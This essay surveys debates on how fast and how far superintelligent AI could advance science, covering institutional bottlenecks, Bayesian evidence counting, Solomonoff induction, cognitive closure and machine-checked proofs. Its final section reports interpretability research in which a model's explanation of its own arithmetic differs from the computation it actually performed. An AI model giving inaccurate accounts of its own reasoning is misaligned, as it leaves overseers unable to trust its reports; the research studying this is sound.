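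Chollet also argued that bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear. He thought physics had not advanced faster between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single unified agent. Neither man offered much evidence about the cause, which matters because an AI would also face a shortage of easy discoveries but might avoid delays caused by bureaucracy.

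### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend a more moderate version of the bottleneck argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how capable the systems are. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent agents.

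Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish that a drug is safe. If discovery takes three years and testing takes seven, a new drug would still take seven years even if discovery were instant. They then ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently.

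People who expect superintelligence soon reply, as Yudkowsky earlier did to Chollet, that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could design its own biological machinery might not need most of what the human economy produces. Some heads of AI companies have similarly predicted a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and object that it often ignores the obstacles.

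The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Kapoor and colleagues are mainly describing how discoveries come to affect people's lives, and their claim is much weaker for the discoveries themselves. A mathematical proof needs no regulator's approval, and Einstein could publish his field equations the same week he completed them. Yudkowsky's reply assumes an AI that is far more capable than any that exists and that people allow to act without asking permission. Kapoor and colleagues have the better case when it comes to systems that work inside hospitals and companies.

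Their evidence about AI research itself is thinner. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They base this largely on the two rejected papers, which came from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to lead. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

Institutional limits also differ from chaos or the speed of light in that people can change them. A government can approve trials faster, or accept evidence that it used to refuse. But some of the delay in drug trials comes from the body rather than the rules. If a drug's side effects take two years to appear, its makers need a two-year trial, unless someone finds an earlier sign of the harm.

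## How much could a better reasoner infer from little evidence?

A mind that needs fewer experiments spends less time waiting for them, so it matters how much a superintelligence could infer from a few observations. Yudkowsky argued in three essays that it could infer vastly more than people do. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), he claimed that Einstein must already have had ample evidence for general relativity when he first thought of the equations. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he added that science normally uses far more data than it needs. *That Alien Message* (2008) describes the extreme case, an ideal reasoner that is already considering general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple.

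### Counting evidence in bits

The essays rely on Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change the odds on a hypothesis:

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

Mercury's orbit is an example. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that astronomers had found an unexplained advance of 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and that general relativity accounts for 43. Suppose the true figure lies between 40 and 50, and that a rival theory would have allowed anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. General relativity made a figure in that range certain, while the rival gave it a one in ten chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, so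 someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now favor general relativity by ten to one.

A bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a ratio of 10 is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. To pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, a reasoner starts from odds of 1 to 999,999. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576, which makes the right hypothesis very slightly more likely than not. Yudkowsky's main example has 100 million hypotheses:

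| Bits of evidence for the right hypothesis | Its probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 24 | 14% |
| 27 | 57% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 34 | 99.4% |

After 20 bits of evidence, about a hundred candidates still fit. It takes 27 bits to make the right one the leading candidate, and only seven more to make it nearly certain.

### Was Einstein entitled to be sure?

Someone asked Einstein what he would have done if the eclipse observations of 1919 had gone against his theory. He replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds, because Einstein needed enough evidence to single out the right equations from an enormous number of possible ones, even if they came to him as a hunch. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory but not the few extra bits needed to trust it.

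The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Yudkowsky answered that theorists don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if they propose ten, he argued, the successful theorists must have had massive evidence.

The table helps show how much of this could be luck. Suppose a hundred physicists have 20 bits of evidence each, and each picks at random one of the hundred or so theories that still fit. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is right, though anyone who is right had grounds for only 1% confidence. So luck among a hundred competitors can replace six or seven bits of evidence, far fewer than 27. Einstein therefore very probably had a great deal of evidence when he wrote down the equations, but his being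 right is much weaker evidence that he had enough to be certain.

### Learning from other laws

Apart from Mercury's orbit, Einstein had almost no data that conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. *Einstein's Speed* argues that his evidence came instead from the laws physicists already knew. These laws conserved energy and momentum, and special relativity had shown that they were the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Einstein expected the law of gravity to share this "character of physical law", so he could rule out most of the equations he might have tried.

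Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction after another. They eventually put atomic clocks on aeroplanes, find that time passes faster at altitude, add another correction, and only much later notice that a single simple theory explains all the corrections. People there would insist that nobody could have found that theory without the clocks. Yudkowsky concludes that the rules of science require more data than a good reasoner needs, because they don't rely on scientists reasoning well from little evidence. He also warns that people remember whoever made a discovery first, and so with the least evidence, which makes armchair reasoning look more reliable than it is.

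The essay went too far in saying that Einstein completed his whole chain of reasoning without any mistake that required experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915, when he gave up general covariance. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein returned to it was that his theory had made the advance of Mercury's perihelion too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

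In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the *Entwurf* theory implied for Mercury's orbit. They first got about 1,800 seconds of arc per century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The corrected answer was 18. Janssen and Renn say that Einstein kept quiet about this result and continued to work on the theory, which they consider perfectly rational. Explaining less than half of the discrepancy was disappointing, but it did not refute the theory. Einstein listed the result among his reasons for abandoning the theory only in November 1915, after he had found other faults.

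A later reader of the essay added that Einstein's early prediction for the bending of starlight was wrong too. It was about half the final value, and only bad luck stopped the expeditions that would have tested it.

Under the corrected history, Einstein still deserves most of the credit that Yudkowsky gives him. If general principles had cut 100 million candidates to four, they would have supplied more than 24 of the 27 bits needed to identify the right one. But anyone who chose among those four at random would be wrong three times in four. Einstein needed data and a good deal of checking to get the last few bits.

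### Why shorter hypotheses start ahead

So far every hypothesis has started with the same odds, which is unrealistic. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses a rule for prior odds that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Solomonoff combined Bayes' rule with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

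In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream of data. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. The reasoner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. For example, the data 0101010101 fit both a program that repeats "01" forever and one that prints the same ten digits and then only zeros. If the switch to zeros takes 15 extra bits to specify, the second program has 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768, of the first one's weight.

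The method learns quickly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that if a program of length p bits generates the data, the method makes at most about 1.4p wrong predictions, no matter how much data there is. For a world that a 1,000-bit program could generate, that is at most about 1,400 wrong predictions. This is the best reason to think that human science is far from the limit of what a reasoner could infer from little evidence.

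However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, which stops mattering in the long run but could matter with only three frames of video. Leike notes that this amount can be large enough to prevent any finite-time guarantee that holds for every language.

General relativity illustrates the difficulty. Readers of *Einstein's Arrogance* argued about how long the theory is. One wrote it as G = 8πT and said that hardly any other equation would meet the requirements. Another replied that each of those letters stands for an expression that fills a page when written out in terms of the metric, and that any equation looks short if each side has a one-letter name. A third suggested that most of the information lay in the decision to use curved spacetime at all, after which few choices remained. That seems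 right, and it means that general relativity is short in a language that already contains curved geometry and much longer in one that doesn't.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* is mainly a story. People on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 see stars flicker at one bit per second, in a pattern that turns out to encode a picture about 4 million bits long. More pictures follow, ten years apart. By the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects move in the senders' world. The people stand for a fast AI, and the slow senders for us.

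Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to an ideal reasoner that sees our world through a webcam. He claims it would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". It might guess the theory from a single frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames a time Δt apart, its acceleration is

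(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

which comes to about 9.8 metres per second squared, downwards. Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights.

Newton's and Einstein's theories give almost exactly the same fall. Over a height h, the relativistic correction is of the order of

gh/c² = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

for a one-metre drop, where g is the acceleration of gravity and c the speed of light. If a camera can place the apple to one part in a thousand, it resolves a millimetre. The correction would move the apple by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

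Measurements from ordinary video are usually less precise than one part in a thousand. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026), in *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, filmed ten drops of a ball over two metres and calculated g from each. The results had a spread of about 2% at 120 frames per second and 4% at 30. More footage would improve precision slowly, since random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of measurements. Getting from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁶ would require 10²⁶ frames, which would take several million times the age of the universe to film at 30 frames per second.

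A better instrument can detect the effect. The same expression, gh/c², gives the fractional difference in rate between two clocks at different heights. In *Resolving the gravitational redshift within a millimeter atomic sample*, Bothwell, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) had to build one of the world's best atomic clocks to measure a difference of about 10⁻¹⁹ across a single millimetre of ultracold strontium atoms.

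The frames of the apple are therefore, for all practical purposes, equally probable under both theories, so seeing them leaves the prior odds unchanged. Under Solomonoff's rule, those odds depend on how much longer one theory is than the other. If general relativity takes 10 more bits to specify than Newton's theory, it remains about a thousand times less likely. If it takes 100 more bits, the factor is about 10³⁰. In a language where general relativity is shorter, it is more likely both before and after the apple falls.

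Considering a theory takes much less evidence than favouring it. Solomonoff's reasoner considers general relativity before the first frame arrives, because it gives some weight to every program. In that sense Yudkowsky's claim is true, but it would be true without the apple. To be useful, the theory would need a probability high enough to act on. The fall alone doesn't give that to Einstein's theory or even to Newton's, because a simpler theory, that things just accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, also explains it.

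### titotal's objections

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the apple passage. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decently high probability after one frame and a blade of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal allows that other readings are possible. But an AI can't use a theory that it merely lists among countless others, so only the stronger reading matters for what an AI could achieve.

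According to Newton, all masses attract each other, yet two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but either distance is invisible.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but this took an experiment designed for the purpose, with heavy balls and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out the wind.

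To explain the fall in Newton's way, the reasoner has to suppose a planet out of view, some 10²⁵ times more massive than anything in the picture. titotal considers several rival explanations simpler, including a camera on a steadily accelerating spaceship. Some readers replied that a reasoner would naturally expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and would not find planets a strange idea once it had thought of attraction between masses. The spaceship example also helps Yudkowsky's side a little, because Einstein started from the likeness between gravity and acceleration when he began work on general relativity in 1907.

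Another objection concerns Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Readers answered that this is the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point is spread over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that it would be worth considering but asked what in the frames shows that gravity varies with distance at all. Nothing in them does, because over a one-metre drop near the ground, g changes by about three parts in ten million, which is thousands of times too small for the camera to detect.

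### What else is in the picture?

The better replies drew on the rest of the image, which contains shadows, colours and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A reasoner might work out from these how light behaves and arrive at Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Those would lead it to special relativity and then to a theory of gravity consistent with it. Readers also pointed out that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum physics.

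titotal granted that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows everything Einstein knew. But a webcam records only three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue, and a reasoner can't reconstruct the full spectrum of the light from those. It also doesn't know what the filters are. Whether general relativity is a natural guess thus depends largely on whether the pictures contain enough about light to require special relativity. Nobody in the discussion calculated this.

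The critique's pictures of an apple and of grass were a trick, because they came from computer graphics whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. titotal argued that an AI must seriously consider that its whole world might be a simulation, and that simulators would include only the simplest laws they needed. Some readers replied that even a fake apple was made by someone who has seen apples and lives in a universe with its own physics. In principle, an ideal reasoner could use that too. Still, it must work out where its pictures come from before it can learn physics from them.

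One defender of Yudkowsky argued that the basic laws of physics might take less than a kilobyte to write as a program, while a few images contain megabytes. According to Yudkowsky, a reasoner can't expect one more bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. By that standard, a few images could contain more than enough information to identify the laws. But most data are far less informative than this limit allows. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which contains hardly any more information than a bad camera would record there. In a video of an object falling at constant acceleration, new frames add very little by the 21st.

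A more technical difficulty is that Solomonoff's programs have to print the actual pixels, so a program that contains the laws of physics must also describe the planet, the apple, the light and how the camera turns light into numbers. Another reader argued that this description is much longer than the laws themselves. Its length doesn't affect the odds between two programs that share it, but a program with cruder laws, or one that just moves a red patch down a grid, might print the same frames with a much shorter description of the scene.

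Adding a physical law to a program makes it shorter overall only if the law shortens the rest of the program by more than its own length. With three frames of a falling apple, general relativity would make the program longer, because it wouldn't shorten the description of the fall. A long and varied video would make the laws more useful, because the same few laws could shorten the description of thousands of different events. The defender guessed that a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest might be enough to find the laws, which is possible.

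### From the ideal to a real machine

The ideal reasoner also has unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber (2003) notes in *The New AI* that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, so no machine could carry it out exactly. Even a modest imitation would need far too much computation if it worked by brute force. There are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, programs exactly 400 bits long, roughly the length of 50 typed characters. That is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates the universe can have performed so far. The defender's estimate that the laws of physics take less than a kilobyte allows for programs of up to 8,000 bits.

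A physical reasoner would therefore need shortcuts that lead it to promising theories without listing all the others. Einstein had such shortcuts, and a superintelligence would presumably have better ones. But the mathematics of ideal reasoning doesn't show how good these shortcuts can get. Ngo (2020) argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that this makes the ideal of little use for understanding human reasoning or advanced AI.

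*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) goes further and denies that Einstein's success had to be Bayesian. It argues that none of the theorems usually offered in favour of Bayesian reasoning covers a problem with as many possible answers as Einstein's. Statisticians also tend to find methods that work and only afterwards ask whether they are Bayesian. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's ideal, but it weakens the bit-counting argument less. Whatever method a reasoner uses, it can't reliably pick one theory out of a million unless something it knows distinguishes that theory from the rest.

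Yudkowsky therefore makes a strong case that human scientists don't come close to using all the information in their data, but he doesn't estimate how much closer a machine could come. Even an ideal reasoner can't detect a difference that its instruments didn't record, which is titotal's main point. titotal also says that in practice an advanced AI would hardly have to start from three frames of an apple. It could read the measurements of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had published decades before Einstein explained them. It would then have to find the right theory among the many that would fit, and researchers have begun to test whether models trained only on old texts can do this.

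## Could an AI understand what no human can?

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner gives some weight to every theory that a computer program can express, so it cannot miss the right one by failing to think of it. People may not have that guarantee. If the human brain cannot form some ideas, a limit philosophers call cognitive closure, no amount of data or effort will lead a person to a theory that depends on them. An AI with a different kind of mind might then find such a theory and be unable to explain it to any human.

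### Rats, monkeys and people

The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and people may be able to grasp more still. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything that is real.

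Colin McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it could not explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that the boiling of water needs an explanation, but it would never find one. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain produces experience, but that neither introspection nor the study of the brain can lead us to it. He considers the possibility that an "Einstein-like genius" will solve the problem one day, but suspects that genius would not be enough.

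Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, had already argued that some facts are beyond human concepts. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. A scientist could learn all about the bat's brain and still not know what this is like for the bat. Nagel thought there might be facts that people could not comprehend "even if the species lasted forever", because the human mind can't work with the concepts they require. Similarly, he wrote, intelligent Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that humans had none.

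Nagel returned to the subject in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), with a comparison that Edward examines in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009). Nagel argued that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand many things that other adults can, so beings as far above us might understand things that we can't. Some philosophers reply that we can't make sense of a truth that our own concepts could never express. Edward thinks Nagel never dealt with their reasons, and offers an example that avoids the dispute. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation but can't follow how they combine.

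An AI's discovery could be beyond human understanding even if every concept in it were familiar. This has already happened in chess, where computers have worked out endgames in which the shortest forced win takes hundreds of moves, and grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of those moves.

### Newton's absurdity

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he regards the existence of mysteries as a truism of biology. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to follow the same pattern. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train. People need instruments to navigate as ants and bees do. A question is therefore a mystery only for a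 particular kind of creature, and Chomsky allows that "some differently structured intelligence" might find our mysteries simple.

Chomsky's main historical example is Newton. In the seventeenth century, scientists thought that understanding a motion meant explaining it by contact, as in a machine with gears and levers, but Newton's gravity acted across empty space. Newton himself called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he looked for a better explanation for the rest of his life. According to Chomsky, later physicists got used to the absurdity by giving up on making the world intelligible and settling for intelligible theories about it.

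Hume concluded that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity in which they would always remain. But in general relativity, changes in the curvature of spacetime spread from place to place no faster than light, so nothing acts across a distance. Chomsky could reply that curved spacetime is no easier to imagine than a pull through empty space. Still, after about 230 years physicists had removed the feature that Newton found absurd, which is a reason to distrust anyone who declares a question permanently closed.

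### Deutsch's universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the comparison with animals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. He infers that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. By an AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means a machine that can create explanations as people do. He thinks there is basically only one way to create them, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. On his view, even the difference between how people and an AGI think would be shallow.

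A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time counts as a universal computer too, because Turing showed that the steps can be as simple as reading a symbol, writing another and moving one square left or right. No rat can follow a written list of such steps. This is the strongest point in Deutsch's favor, because it means people may differ from rats in a way that no AI could differ from people.

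In an earlier book, Deutsch also argued that believing in a reality only superhuman minds could explain amounts to appealing to the supernatural. That doesn't follow, since electrons aren't supernatural even though monkeys can't explain them. Deutsch would answer that monkeys can't explain anything, whereas people can explain whatever has an explanation. But that reply assumes the ability to explain is all or nothing, which McGinn and Nagel deny.

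Chomsky replied to a different claim of Deutsch's, that human progress has no bounds. He wrote that the search for better explanations may be infinite but that infinite does not mean limitless, since English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from endless progress that people will eventually understand everything. It works less well against the argument from computers, because a universal computer can run every possible program, not just an infinite subset of them.

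### Running a mind by hand

The weakness in the argument from computers is the step from running a program to understanding what it does. Part of the problem is that a person would take too long to run the program by hand. To produce one token, a language model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years, to produce the same token.

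Deutsch would give the person a computer. The computer would do the work in a fraction of a second, but the person would see only the result.

Universality means that a person with unlimited time could in principle run any mind that is a program, but it doesn't follow that the person would share its thoughts. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who answers questions written in Chinese by following rules written in English. His answers could be excellent although he doesn't know a word of Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the man and the rules together understand Chinese, and they may be right, but the man on his own still doesn't. A nine-year-old could also carry out Turing's simple steps, but that doesn't mean the child could understand general relativity.

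The argument is stronger if the technology enlarges the brain itself, giving a person more working memory or faster neurons. A child who plays chess often comes to see the checkmate as they grow up, and an adult with a better brain might come to see what an AI sees. But Nagel, as Edward reads him, would no longer count such a person as one of "us", so the two sides would mostly be disagreeing about the word "human". For people with the brains they have now, Deutsch's exception for speed and memory is a large concession, because nobody could finish a thought that takes 63,000 years.

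### Theories that nobody can picture

Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes representing part of the world, which means having an accurate theory of it, from grasping a theory intuitively, so that it makes sense. People easily grasped Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, but it was false. Quantum mechanics, by contrast, allows a particle to be in two places at once. Physicists can't imagine this any better than the rest of us, but they use the theory's equations to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately.

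Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing being bewildered by a subject with being unable to find the true theory of it. In their view, he shows only that consciousness bewilders us, as quantum mechanics does. This is a little unfair, because McGinn also gives reasons for thinking that introspection could never supply the missing concept. But those reasons are specific to consciousness, and McGinn himself suggests that the strangest parts of quantum theory and cosmology may lie just inside the bounds of human intelligence.

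Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but its parts are easy to count. A cube that moves in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, sweeps out a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners where it starts and 8 where it stops, so the tesseract has 16 corners. The cube has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces out another as it moves, so the tesseract has 32 edges. Counting the square faces the same way gives 6 + 6 + 12 = 24. Anyone who has followed this count knows something true about an object they can't imagine.

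Boudry and colleagues also object that Chomsky and McGinn judge people by what a single brain can do unaided. No one scientist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists as a group do. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people all extend what a mind can do, and can be combined in endless ways. Boudry and colleagues therefore ask anyone who calls a question a mystery to show that no combination of these aids could bring us closer to an answer. This is almost impossible to show, since nobody can survey every aid that people might invent. But it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who call a question a mystery, given how many of our present aids would have surprised Newton.

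*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) calls human language "horribly limited" and raises the possibility that mathematics is too, because people ultimately formulate it in language. If so, aids such as pencils and computers might only take us further in directions our brains already allow. An AI that learned from human writing would start with the same language and mathematics, though it might not be confined to them.

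### Proofs too long to read

Mathematics has the clearest cases of people knowing that something is true without understanding why. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. For each arrangement, the computer checked that the map could be shrunk and that a four-colouring of the smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. Any map smaller than the smallest one that needs five colours can be coloured with four, so the original can be too, and this contradiction proves that no map needs a fifth colour.

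The strategy for proving the four color theorem can be described in a paragraph, but the checking was far too long to do by hand, so a computer program did it. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, partly because the program might contain a mistake and partly because a thousand separate checks don't explain why four colors are enough. In 2005, Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, and checked it with a program called Coq. This removed most of the worry about mistakes but didn't explain why four colors are enough.

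Lean, a newer program of the same kind, is now the one mathematicians use most, and it has checked some of the best-known AI proofs of 2026. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, where the theorem works like a specification and the proof like an object that has to meet it. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether it does by applying fixed rules one step at a time. Checking takes no insight, and the rules are the same whoever wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is as good as any other, even if it came from an AI that nobody trusts.

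Suppose that an AI produces a formal proof of ten million lines, and that a person can check one line every ten seconds. The whole proof takes 100 million seconds. At eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, a day, that is

100,000,000 / 28,800 ≈ 3,472 days

or about 9.5 years without a day off. A checker that got through 1,000 lines a second would finish in under three hours. It would also be more reliable. If the reader misjudged only one line in 10,000, that would still be 1,000 mistakes.

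At the end, the reader would know that each line followed from earlier ones, but would have forgotten almost all the lines. Mathematicians usually mean more than this by understanding a proof. Someone who understands one can say which steps matter, explain the main idea in a page or so and predict what would go wrong without one of the assumptions. Vlerick and Boudry describe understanding as a coherent web of connected ideas about a subject, and reading lines in order doesn't create one. The reader would be much like Edward's child, who can see every move on the board but not why the moves lead to checkmate.

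Length alone doesn't make a proof incomprehensible. If a ten-million-line proof consisted of 1,000 main steps with 10,000 lines of detail each, a mathematician could study how the steps fit together and let Lean check the details. Similarly, mathematicians already cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Someone might also find a shorter proof later. A proof would be harder to understand if it had no such structure and could only be summarized by saying that each of its billion cases works out.

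A proof checker also doesn't check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. In Lean's main library of mathematics, 1/0 = 0 is a theorem because division by zero is defined to give zero. The convention is harmless to people who know it, but others could easily misread a result that depends on it. And if a definition describes objects that can't exist, every statement about those objects can be proved. People therefore still have to understand the theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Some conferences now go further and ask authors to show they understand the work they submit.

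Physics has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A checker could confirm that general relativity's equations imply an extra shift of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's perihelion, but only astronomers could find out whether the shift occurs.

### Truths beyond an AI

Boudry and colleagues report that the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind, evolved or not, has a structure that limits the thoughts it can have. He called the idea of a mind without such limits "just incoherent". If Fodor is right, an AI is also unable to grasp some truths, though not necessarily the same ones as humans. But engineers can enlarge or redesign an AI within months, while the human brain stays as it is, so a later AI may grasp truths that an earlier one could not.

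An AI may be unable to know some truths that are familiar to us. Nagel thought Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still not know what human experience is like. Similarly, an AI could read every published description of toothache and still not know what one feels like. Nobody knows whether present systems have any experiences, so we can't say how much of human experience they are unable to know.

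Mathematics limits what any computer can do. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Suppose that a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops, so H is wrong about D either way. The proof applies to any AI that runs on a computer, however intelligent it is. Vlerick and Boudry would not call this cognitive closure, because they reserve that term for limits that come from a particular kind of mind.

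Some fairly short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. This follows from work by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who proved that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If a computer could calculate how long any statement's shortest proof could be, a program could decide this by trying every proof up to that length. No such calculation exists, so as statements get longer, the proofs that some of them need grow faster than any formula a computer could calculate. An AI could find and check some of the proofs that are too long for people, and a larger AI could manage more, but for a computer of any size there are theorems whose shortest proofs would not fit in its memory.

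## Do today's AI systems think as people do?

Deutsch expects any machine that can create explanations to think in basically the same way as people. Researchers can test part of this on today's language models by looking inside them and by comparing their behaviour with ours. Some studies compare concepts, meaning representations of things such as dogs or numbers. Others compare the steps that lead from a question to an answer. A model could share our concepts and still reach its answers by different steps, just as a grandmaster and a chess engine both distinguish bishops from knights but choose their moves differently.

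### How a model adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of unfamiliar steps comes from addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute network that approximates the original but has 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. The researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they expected.

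"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two calculations that run side by side when a language model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other fixes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum that ends in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one nearest to 92 is 95. The estimate can therefore be off by almost 5 and the answer will still be right.

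Children learn to do this differently. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described this method, although they had found the same two calculations as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned separately to add and to describe adding. When it describes adding, it imitates explanations that people wrote in its training data. People can also be wrong about their own thinking, as Einstein was late in life about how he found his field equations. Still, the mismatch makes asking a model a poor way to find out how it thinks.

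The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

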